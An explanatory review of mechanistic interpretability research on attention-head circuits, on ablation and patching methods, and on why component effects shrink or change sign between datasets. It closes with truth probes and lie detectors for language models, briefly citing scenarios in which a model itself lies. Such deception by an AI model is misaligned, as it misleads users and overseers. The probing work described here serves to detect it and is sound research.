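# Why circuit findings in language models change sign between datasets, and what replication science suggests

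## What does it mean for a circuit finding to reverse?

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) reports a reversal in the small language model Gemma-2b. Switching off one attention head (head 3 in layer 9) raises the probability of a false capital city by 0.13 on average when the prompt asserts the falsehood in a single sentence, but lowers it by 0.17 when a paragraph of coherent text supports the falsehood.

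Results like these come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that aims to understand the computational mechanisms behind what neural networks can do (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). A typical study disables part of a model on a collection of prompts (a stimulus set, or dataset), records how the output changes, and then describes the part in general terms, for example as a head that copies names or one that recalls facts. Such a finding reverses when disabling the same part in the same way shifts the output in opposite directions on two stimulus sets, and the difference is larger than chance variation in the sampled prompts can explain.

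### From text to prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one.

Almost all of the work on circuits concerns one type of network, the transformer, and rests on a description of it by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token enters as a vector, its embedding. At every position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Part of the addition comes from attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions. A head computes weights over the current and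 earlier tokens (its attention pattern), forms a weighted sum of what the stream holds at those positions, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the stream at the current position. The rest comes from an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. In symbols, with h for the stream after layer l at some position, a for the summed output of the heads and f for the output of the MLP:

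h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in this field usually study, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers write 10.7 for head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero.

Because the contributions add up, we can ask how much a single head adds to a given logit. A head's weights are fixed after training, but its attention pattern and the vector it adds still depend on the residual stream it receives, and therefore on the prompt and how earlier layers processed it. The same head can therefore raise the correct answer's logit on some prompts and lower it on others.

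### A running task and its circuit

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". This is indirect object identification, or IOI: of two names, the model has to choose the one that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects, and measured GPT-2 small by its logit difference:

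logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive value means the model prefers the right name. Over 100,000 prompts the mean was 3.56, which corresponds to Mary being about 35 times as probable as John (e to the power 3.56). The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then traced this behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a task. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass that information to the end of the sentence, where they steer attention away from the repeated name. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Smaller groups of heads support these steps.

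### Ablation, patching and attribution

Researchers test whether a head matters by ablation, which means removing its contribution and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over reference prompts. Their reference prompts had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a name appeared in a given position, but not which name it was or whether it was repeated.

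Activation patching is more targeted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. For IOI, the clean prompt could be the running sentence, and the corrupted prompt could be the same sentence with "John gave" changed to "Mary gave", so that the right answer becomes "John". We run the model on the corrupted prompt and save one head's output, then run it on the clean prompt with that head's output replaced by the saved one. We compare the logit difference with that of an undisturbed clean run, and repeat this for every head of interest. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows which are sufficient to restore it. The two methods can pick out different components. For example, if either of two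 heads can do a job alone, restoring one of them is enough to recover the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no effect.

Patching takes a separate run of the model for each component, which becomes expensive for large models. Attribution scores are a cheaper estimate. For a connection from component u to component v, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives the basic score as

(z′ − z) · ∇L

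where z and z′ are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and ∇L is the gradient of the chosen loss with respect to the input of v. The product estimates how far the loss would move if one patched that connection. Since a gradient can be zero at one point even where the connection matters, a refined version (EAP-IG) accumulates gradients along a straight path between the two inputs. Automated methods compute such scores for each prompt, average them over the dataset, and keep the top-ranked connections. By the time a circuit appears, any disagreement between prompts has already gone into the average.

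### The component effect and its sign

A component effect is the signed change in a chosen output measure when researchers ablate or alter a component:

effect = (measure with the component ablated) − (measure in the full model)

averaged over a stimulus set. If ablating a head takes the mean logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5, its effect is −1.0, and the head was supporting the right answer. A positive effect means that the model does better without it.

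The literature has no single sign convention. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) defines the patching effect as the gap between a corrupted run and the same run with a clean activation restored. Under this definition, a helpful component scores above zero, whereas in an ablation study it scores below zero. Readers who compare signs between papers need to convert them to the same convention first, or they will mistake differences in notation for reversals.

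The choice of measure also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to logits, whereas probabilities respond to logits exponentially. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. The Gemma-2b figures are changes in probability, so their sizes are hard to compare across two prompt sets with different starting points. Their signs are safer to compare because, on any single prompt, this nonlinearity can change the size of an effect but not its sign. A logit difference and a probability can still change in opposite directions. For example, when "Mary" is the right answer, a head that promotes names in general might raise the logit for "John" more than the logit for "Mary" while taking probability away from every word that is not a name. Ablating that head would then improve the logit difference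 but lower the probability of "Mary".

### Faithfulness, and why it leaves the range from 0 to 1

Faithfulness concerns a whole circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and ask how much of the behaviour survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the formula

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the mean logit difference, G the full model, C the circuit alone, and ∅ the empty circuit, with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.5 and the empty circuit 0.5. A circuit that scores 2.9 has a faithfulness of 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8.

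The numerator can be negative or larger than the denominator. A circuit that scores 0.2 does worse than the empty circuit, so f = −0.3 / 3.0 = −0.1. For example, the circuit that Rai and colleagues found for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit that scores 4.1 gets f = 3.6 / 3.0 = 1.2. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer, or when the full model gets worse on new prompts but the circuit does not. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that mention the indirect object three times. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 1.23, the circuit's stayed near 3.1, and the ratio of circuit to model rose from 0.90 to 2.59. (This ratio equals f only if the empty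 circuit scores zero.) At 2.59, the circuit no longer behaves like the full model and so fails to explain it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore scores how well a circuit performs separately from how close it stays to the full model.

The denominator can also distort f. If the full model does only slightly better than the empty circuit, f becomes very large, and if it does worse, f changes sign even when C's performance stays the same. So a negative faithfulness score is not by itself evidence that any component has reversed.

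### Shrinkage, disappearance, reversal

Suppose ablating a head changes the logit difference by −1.0 on one stimulus set, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to −0.8. A second set might give any of these results:

| Effect on the second set | 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.2 | Shrinkage: same sign, smaller |
| −0.02 | −0.10 to +0.06 | Disappearance: at most a trace remains |
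| +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.5 | Undecided |
| +0.5 | +0.3 to +0.7 | Reversal |

The undecided case is easy to misread. An effect of +0.1 has the opposite sign from −1.0 and differs from it by far more than sampling error, but its interval also includes zero and small negative effects. Establishing a reversal requires two effects that are each distinguishable from zero and have opposite signs. Li and colleagues' table of heads shows the pattern of a reversal, but it gives averages without intervals, so readers can't tell how certain each sign is. The effects of two other heads in the same table only shrank, one of them from +0.18 to +0.04. Statisticians use "heterogeneity" for variation in true effects, as distinct from sampling error, and "tau" for the standard deviation of those effects.

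An effect near zero can mean that a component does nothing on these prompts, or that something else replaces it once it is ablated. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do little took over the copying.

If a head's effect has mixed signs within each dataset, its average effect can also reverse between datasets just because the mix of prompts changes. Imagine a head whose ablation changes the logit difference by −1.0 on prompts of type A and by +1.0 on prompts of type B. A dataset with 70% type A gives an average of −0.4, and a dataset with 30% type A gives +0.4, although the head's effect on each type of prompt is the same in both. Readers can rarely rule this out from published averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not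 Robust* that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many single prompts, where faithfulness scores run from below 0% to far above 100%. Scores were also systematically higher when the sentence opened with the giver ("John and Mary") than when it opened with the receiver. These scores are for a circuit rather than single heads, but they give good reason to look at the spread before interpreting a mean.

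Some components consistently work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two, heads 10.7 and 11.10, and named them negative name movers because they attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, but lower its logit. "Negative" refers to their contribution. Their component effect is positive under the convention above, since the model's logit difference rises without them. This finding is stable on IOI prompts, so it is not a reversal.

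Head 10.7 does show, however, how a finding could reverse even when the head's behavior stays the same. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined the head on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression*. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and makes the model less likely to predict the word again. They estimate that this accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. The head improves the model's predictions across ordinary text, but the same operation hurts in IOI, where the right answer is a word from earlier in the prompt. If we score the head by how much it helps the right answer, its sign depends on whether that answer is a repeated word. Scoring it by its effect on repeated words instead removes much of the contradiction.

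### Rerunning, replicating, and testing elsewhere

Researchers who say a finding replicates can mean three things, which differ greatly in strength. The first is that rerunning the same code on the same prompts gives the same number, as it should. This checks for bugs, lost settings and misreported results, but shows nothing about other prompts. The second is that the finding holds on fresh prompts of the same kind, made by putting new names, places and objects into the same templates. This tests whether the first result depended partly on the particular names, places and objects drawn. The held-out test sets on which researchers commonly report faithfulness are tests of this second kind. The third is that the finding holds on prompts of another kind, which change something the original templates held constant, such as the syntax, the number of people or how often a name occurs.

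GPT-2 small's performance on IOI can change much more with a new kind of prompt than with fresh prompts of the same kind. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and Nainani and colleagues got 3.48 on 200 prompts generated by the same strategy. When both teams inserted a sentence that repeats the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day" or "Mary was happy", the logit difference fell to 1.23 in one study and 2.12 in the other. Wang and colleagues saw no drop when the added sentence repeated the subject instead, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The two teams also got rather different numbers from what looks like the same change, so a result from one new prompt set should not be assumed to hold for all the others.

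To support a general claim about a component, such as "this head copies names", researchers need to repeat the test on several other kinds of prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that ablation and patching support claims about how an edit changes a measure over a set of prompts, and that broader claims need further assumptions or evidence. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) frames the problem as one of samples and populations. It mainly addresses whether a finding in one model holds in others, and notes that prompts are a further axis of generalization. In both cases, researchers have to say which population of models or prompts they mean before anyone can judge whether the sample represents it.

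Testing a circuit on new prompts of the same kind cannot replace testing it on other kinds, even when the results agree closely. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in several models. Within a task, the shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components identified for an individual prompt. Yet ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Replication within each task would have confirmed that those components matter, but would not have shown that they matter about as much for the other tasks. If the claim is only that a head supports the right name on sentences from 15 given templates, new sentences from those templates are the right test.

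## Which findings about attention heads have shrunk or changed sign?

The sign change in Gemma-2b is part of a dispute over whether attention heads have fixed roles. A model that reads "The capital of France is Rome" and must then name the capital of France can answer from its training ("Paris") or from the prompt ("Rome"). Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that memory heads recall the learned fact, context heads retrieve the claim in the prompt, and the two groups have opposing effects on the answer.

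### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues based this account on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and used only questions that the model answers correctly when nothing in the prompt contradicts the answer. They used gradients to estimate how much each answer depended on each head, then selected the top 5% of heads for the remembered answer and the top 5% for the prompt's answer. The outputs of the two groups favoured different capitals. They suggested that the groups "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity during knowledge conflicts".

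If so, pruning the context heads (setting their outputs to zero) should make a model answer from memory, and pruning the memory heads should make it answer from the prompt. On questions about capitals, averaged across eight models, pruning the context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning the memory heads raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

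Jin and colleagues then applied the heads they had chosen on capitals to other relations, and concluded that the heads were universal. But the effect shrank in GPT-2 XL, where pruning context heads raised the share of remembered answers by 39 percentage points for capitals, 32 for official languages, 14 for countries and 12 for continents. Pruning still raised the share, from 47.2% to 93.3%, when they rewrote the false claim as a short document. These documents were not very persuasive, though, since the unpruned model still gave the remembered answer almost half the time.

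Li and colleagues used far more persuasive text. They compared three kinds of prompt about capitals. A clean prompt has only the sentence to complete. A substitution prompt first states a false capital in one sentence. A coherent prompt adds several sentences that elaborate on the false statement, such as a description of Beijing as the cultural and political heart of France. Gemma-2b named the right capital on 94.1% of clean prompts, 15.1% of substitution prompts and 1.1% of coherent prompts.

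They then zero-ablated individual heads and measured the change in the probability of each answer. These are the four heads whose removal raised the false capital most on substitution prompts:

| Head | False capital, substitution | False capital, coherent | True capital, substitution | True capital, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
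| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

A positive number means that the answer becomes more likely when the head is removed, so the intact head suppresses that answer. The paper calls all four heads "context heads" because removing them promotes the context answer on substitution prompts, but in Jin and colleagues' scheme, a head that works against the context answer would be a memory head. On substitution prompts, heads 9.3 and 13.5 suppress the false capital and support the true one, and on coherent prompts they do the opposite. Heads 8.0 and 15.6 suppress the false capital on both types of prompt, though less on coherent prompts, and their effect on the true capital does not change.

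### How firm is the Gemma result?

Chance variation between capitals is probably not the explanation. Li and colleagues kept the roughly 190 capitals that Gemma-2b knew, out of about 200 in the dataset. If the effect of removing a head varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average would be about 0.02. The effects of heads 9.3 and 13.5 on the false capital would then be at least five standard errors from zero in both conditions. The true standard deviation could be larger, so published confidence intervals would help.

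The choice of heads is a bigger limitation. Li and colleagues picked these four because they had large effects on substitution prompts, and selecting for large effects produces some shrinkage on any second dataset. We also can't use the two reversals among these four heads to estimate how many of the model's heads reverse.

It is also unclear which difference between the prompts flips the sign. The coherent prompts are longer than the substitution prompts, and they end with an explicit question and the start of an answer. Length alone can strongly affect a model's answers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models and found that a coherent passage made all of them more likely to follow the prompt. But in Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells had a similar effect, raising the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In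 some other model families, unrelated text had the opposite effect. They measured answers and did not ablate heads, so this doesn't show what happened inside Gemma-2b, but a replication should include a long, irrelevant paragraph before anyone attributes the reversal to coherence.

Li and colleagues also found a much broader pattern when they removed the attention module, the MLP or both from each layer in turn and tracked the probability of the true capital. Almost every removal lowered that probability on clean prompts and raised it on coherent prompts, while the results on substitution prompts were mixed. Removing a whole layer never raised it on all three kinds of prompt. Removing only the MLP did so in one of the 26 layers, and removing only the attention module did so in six.

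The different starting points could produce much of this apparent mass reversal. On coherent prompts, the true capital's probability starts at about 0.03, so it can hardly fall. On clean prompts, which the model gets right, it has much more room to fall than to rise. Any damage that makes the model less confident in its top answer would therefore lower the true capital's probability on clean prompts and raise it on coherent ones, whatever the layer normally does.

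Heads 9.3 and 13.5 are open to the same objection because, on coherent prompts, removing them weakens the answer the model already favours. But removing head 8.0 or 15.6 strengthens that answer, so removing a head does not always weaken it. Comparing these heads with others would help settle whether the objection holds. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) proposes that researchers interpret a head's effect causally only if it exceeds that of matched controls on held-out data. On a copying task, the five heads the study had selected passed this test against 1,000 draws of controls.

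Part of the original proposal still holds even if the two reversals are real. Li and colleagues ran Jin and colleagues' pruning method on Gemma-2b, again using questions about capitals to choose the heads. Accuracy on capitals rose from 15.1% to 64.3% on substitution prompts and from 1.1% to 88.1% on coherent ones. So a well-chosen set of heads can push the model the same way on both kinds of prompt, although some individual heads do not. The method failed on questions about who wrote a book. Accuracy there fell from 7.7% to 4.8% on substitution prompts, stayed at zero on coherent ones, and dropped from 73.0% to 33.3% on clean prompts.

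Li and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. In their view, one head can carry both kinds of information, and the residual stream it receives from earlier layers determines which one it promotes. They support this with a mathematical model of a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. The second head stores facts and a rule for copying from the prompt, and the relative strength of the two determines the answer. Without the first head, the second stops copying and recalls facts instead. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that ordinary training can produce such a head.

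The model shows that one head can play both roles, but not that heads 9.3 and 13.5 do so in Gemma-2b. Another of their experiments fits the idea that a head's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. On coherent prompts, removing the most helpful head raised the probability of the true capital from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although each removal helped on its own.

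### Facts against copies

A second line of work on the same kind of conflict has had two independent replications. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact ("Apple") or copy the falsehood ("Google"). GPT-2 small copied the falsehood in 96% of cases.

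To see which heads decide the outcome, they projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and took the difference between the two logits:

Δ = logit(Google) − logit(Apple)

This measures what the head itself adds to each answer and, unlike ablation, leaves out its effects through later layers. Attention contributed more to the outcome than the MLP layers did, and a few heads contributed the most. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for about 70% of the negative contributions to Δ, which support the fact. These heads lowered the logit of the falsehood rather than raising the logit of the fact.

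Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention that these two heads pay to the false word by five, which raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reran the study and first found a problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues say they kept only prompts that the model completes correctly without the false statement, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B met this criterion. Dotsinski and colleagues built new datasets that met it, with 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small.

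The main results replicated. Attention still mattered more than the MLP layers, the same few heads stood out, and they still worked by suppressing the falsehood. Boosting the two heads in GPT-2 small raised factual answers from 5% to 46%, close to the original figures even though almost half of the original prompts had failed the filter. However, the replication found no support in Pythia-6.9B for the claim that the model stores the fact at the position of the subject ("iPhone").

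Dotsinski and colleagues then changed the first word of the prompt. After the boost, the share of factual answers ranged from 31% with "Review" to 50% with "Validate". They took this to mean that the boost works much better with some words than with others. They call the boost an ablation, although it strengthens the heads.

Their counts support a different reading, in which the heads' effect on the odds of a factual answer is fairly stable across words, and most of the spread in percentages comes from different shares of factual answers before the boost. Without the boost, "Redefine" gave 304 factual and 5,794 false answers. With it, the counts were 2,722 and 3,177, so the odds of a factual answer rose about 16-fold. The odds rose about 15-fold for "Validate", 13-fold for "Fact Check" and 23-fold for "Review", which had the lowest share of factual answers after the boost.

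Turning the second sentence into a question had a much larger effect on the model's answers. The prompt now read "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:", so the model could no longer simply repeat a sentence. GPT-2 small gave the fact in 49.8% of cases without any boost. In Pythia-6.9B, the fact now had a higher average logit than the falsehood, reversing the original outcome. This reversal was in which answer scored higher, not in the effect of any head. In GPT-2 small, boosting the two heads still favoured the fact, and again raised its odds about 16-fold among prompts that received one of the two answers. However, about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts now received neither.

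The clearest weakening was in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly promoted the falsehood, while support for the fact was spread over many heads. Switching off the first head, or boosting the two that helped the fact most, raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may have no such specialised heads, or projecting outputs onto the vocabulary may fail to find them. Either way, the finding failed to generalise to another model, rather than to another dataset.

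### When the answer is already in the question

The subject matter of the prompts also affected the results. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original GPT-2 prompts into 26 categories and found that two, vehicles and computers, made up more than half of the dataset. Boosting heads 10.7 and 11.10 made the fact the more common answer in these two categories and in a third, internet and telecoms. The falsehood remained the more common answer in every other category.

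The reason seems to be that many product names contain the maker's name, so a model asked who makes the "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007" can copy the answer from the question. Prompts about a celebrity's citizenship don't contain the answer.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this directly in the second replication. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the correct answer. With the two heads boosted tenfold, GPT-2 small gave the correct answer on 71% of these prompts. On the remaining prompts, it gave the correct answer only 23% of the time and neither the correct nor the false answer 45% of the time. Much of the apparent improvement in recall was therefore the model copying a different word once the heads had suppressed the false one. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where boosting raised correct answers from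 about 30% to about 40% on prompts that did not contain the answer.

The effect had the same direction across different wordings. Campregher and colleagues combined three sentence patterns in nine ways, and boosting the heads fivefold increased the number of factual answers in all nine. Boosting random heads in the same layers by moderate amounts did not have this effect, so the result depends on these particular heads.

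Then they replaced the false statement in the prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Factual answers became steadily rarer as the boost to the heads grew, which should not happen if the heads specifically suppress falsehoods. At a tenfold boost, both models gave the fact less than 70% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B often continued with "the" or "also" instead.

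On a large dataset, boosting the same heads helps the right answer when the prompt contains a falsehood and harms it when the prompt contains the truth. This reversal can occur without any change in how the heads behave. Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general, whether the words are true or false, which agrees with what McDougall and colleagues found for head 10.7.

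Campregher and colleagues found a different kind of sign change when they sorted prompts by the type of answer. In GPT-2 small, the most influential heads varied in strength between types but kept their direction. In Pythia-6.9B, head 24.5 promoted the falsehood when the answer was a place and the fact when it was a language, and had little effect when it was an organisation. Head 18.10 also changed direction between types. Averaged over all prompts, their contributions to Δ were 0.03 and 0.00, so anyone looking only at averages would have dismissed both heads. But head 24.5's contribution had a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts.

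These two heads stood out in a search through more than a thousand, and the measure was again each head's own contribution to the logits. Ablating them on new prompts of each type would show whether the model's answers depend on them in opposite ways. The smaller of the two earlier datasets that Dotsinski and colleagues tried provides only weak evidence in the same direction. Among its 228 prompts, which come from a collection called MQuAKE, boosting the two GPT-2 heads increased the number of false answers in one category, "People and Society".

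### An earlier warning from BERT

By 2021, researchers knew that a component can appear to mean different things in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most.

Each of three datasets suggested a clear interpretation of neuron 221, but none of these interpretations held in the other datasets. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most all asked about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia sentences, it seemed to respond to historical events or to an opening date. In novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

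Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% for random groups of sentences. But across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions in the same space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

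They give two main reasons. Each dataset covers only a small region of the space of possible sentences, and a simple classifier could tell the four apart with high accuracy. BERT also places similar sentences close together within a region, so the sentences furthest in any direction are likely to resemble each other, whether or not the direction stands for anything. Annotator errors may add to the effect.

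Bolukbasi and colleagues studied what activates a neuron, not what happens when it is removed, so their work did not measure an effect that could change sign. A researcher who labels a component by the examples that activate it most may be describing the dataset rather than the component. They recommended testing every such interpretation on several datasets.

### Newer cases

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports a sign change for a group of attention heads. The study selected the heads on sentences built from templates and measured how ablating them changed its Negation Effect Score, a measure of how the model handles negation. Ablation raised the score on the templates but lowered it on xNot360, a public dataset, where restoring the heads brought the score back above the baseline. The study attributes the difference to contextual cues that differ between templates and natural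 text. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test any particular cue, and the ablation effect on xNot360 is small.

Other findings have kept their sign on a new task. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts in which some worked examples are corrupted. It identified ten heads that made models susceptible to the bad examples on a task with invented words. Ablating those heads on a second task, inferring an arithmetic-style operator, improved performance with corrupted examples by 3.80% on average across models. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 20 susceptible heads. They shared 4 of the top 20 in another group of heads, which the study links to how the model allocates attention.

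A finding can also hold on only one dataset. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studied Mamba-2, an architecture without attention, and repeated 102 of its experimental conditions on a second collection of text. As a result, it limited one finding, a symmetry involving line breaks, to the original collection.

### How many clear reversals are there?

The cases fall into three groups, and only the last consists of sign changes:

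| Finding | Classification | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b heads 8.0 and 15.6 | Shrinkage | Chosen for their large effects on the first dataset |
| Pruning context heads in GPT-2 XL, beyond capitals | Shrinkage | Starting points differ between relations |
| Boosting GPT-2 heads 10.7 and 11.10 when the subject does not contain the answer | Shrinkage | Many answers are neither the fact nor the falsehood |
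| Specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B | Loss of specialisation | New model, and the method may miss such heads |
| Gemma-2b heads 9.3 and 13.5 | Reversal | No intervals or matched controls |
| Boosting copy-suppressing heads when the prompt is true | Reversal | The heads' operation probably stays the same |
| Pythia-6.9B heads 18.10 and 24.5 | Reversal between answer types | Measured without ablation |
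| Negation heads in GPT-2 | Possible reversal | Small effect on the second dataset |

Only two individual heads, 9.3 and 13.5, have clearly changed sign under ablation, both in the same model and on the same pair of prompt sets. Campregher and colleagues produced the best-supported reversal of any kind by making the prompt true, and it appeared in two models and on thousands of prompts. It also has the simplest explanation, since the heads can do the same thing with either version of the prompt.

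## Why do truth probes and steering vectors sometimes work backwards?

Researchers have documented sign changes far more often for directions in activation space than for attention heads. At each position in the text, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B holds 4,096 numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Some directions in this space track a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. A probe reads the property from the activations, and a steering vector shifts the activations along a direction to change the model's behavior. Both can work backwards on new prompts. A few lines of algebra explain much of the reversal for truth probes on negated statements.

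### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, researchers run a model on statements labelled true or false and record the residual stream at the last token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this form:

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w until the probabilities fit the labels. Since w has as many entries as h, it is a direction in the same space, which researchers call a truth direction.

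Researchers usually evaluate a truth probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe captures the relevant information with the wrong sign, since flipping the sign of its scores would make it nearly perfect.

Probes only read activations. A reversed probe therefore doesn't show that any component has changed its effect on the model's output.

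### The failure on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier lie detector for LLaMA 30b. Their probes were small neural networks, not linear probes, and were trained on affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. When tested on scientific facts, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing.

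They then added the affirmative versions of the test facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered a more specific explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found two directions that separate true statements from false ones. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements lie on the same side whether they are affirmative or negated. Along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, true statements lie on one side if they are affirmative and on the other if they are negated. They found this pattern in LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B.

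### The algebra of the reversal

Let t_A be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false affirmative statements, and let t_N be the same difference for negated statements. We can split the two into a part they share and a part on which they disagree:

t_G = (t_A + t_N) / 2

t_P = (t_A − t_N) / 2

It follows that t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P.

A probe that sees only affirmative statements in training can't tell the two parts apart, so it points roughly along t_G + t_P. (The exact direction also depends on how the activations spread around their averages.) The gap between its average scores for true and false statements is then:

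- on affirmative statements, (t_G + t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = |t_G + t_P|²
- on negated statements, (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The gap on negated statements is negative whenever t_P is longer than t_G. For example, if the two directions are at right angles, and t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 2, the gap is 1 + 4 = 5 on affirmative statements and 1 − 4 = −3 on negated ones. If we swap the lengths, the gaps are 5 and 3, so the gap on negated statements is smaller but still positive. If the lengths are equal, the gap on negated statements is zero.

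Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the reversal. The contributions of t_P cancel, so the average difference between true and false statements is t_G. A probe along t_G has a gap of |t_G|² = 1 on both kinds of statement, which is smaller than 5 because the probe no longer uses the part of the signal that works only for affirmative statements. If the directions aren't at right angles, a probe can use the part of t_G perpendicular to t_P.

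Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that uses labels for both truth and polarity. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the steps: centre the activations, fit one direction to the truth labels and another to the polarity labels, project each activation onto both, and combine the two numbers into a probability. Bürger and colleagues reported that the classifier was about 94% accurate in 52 scenarios where a model itself lies, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

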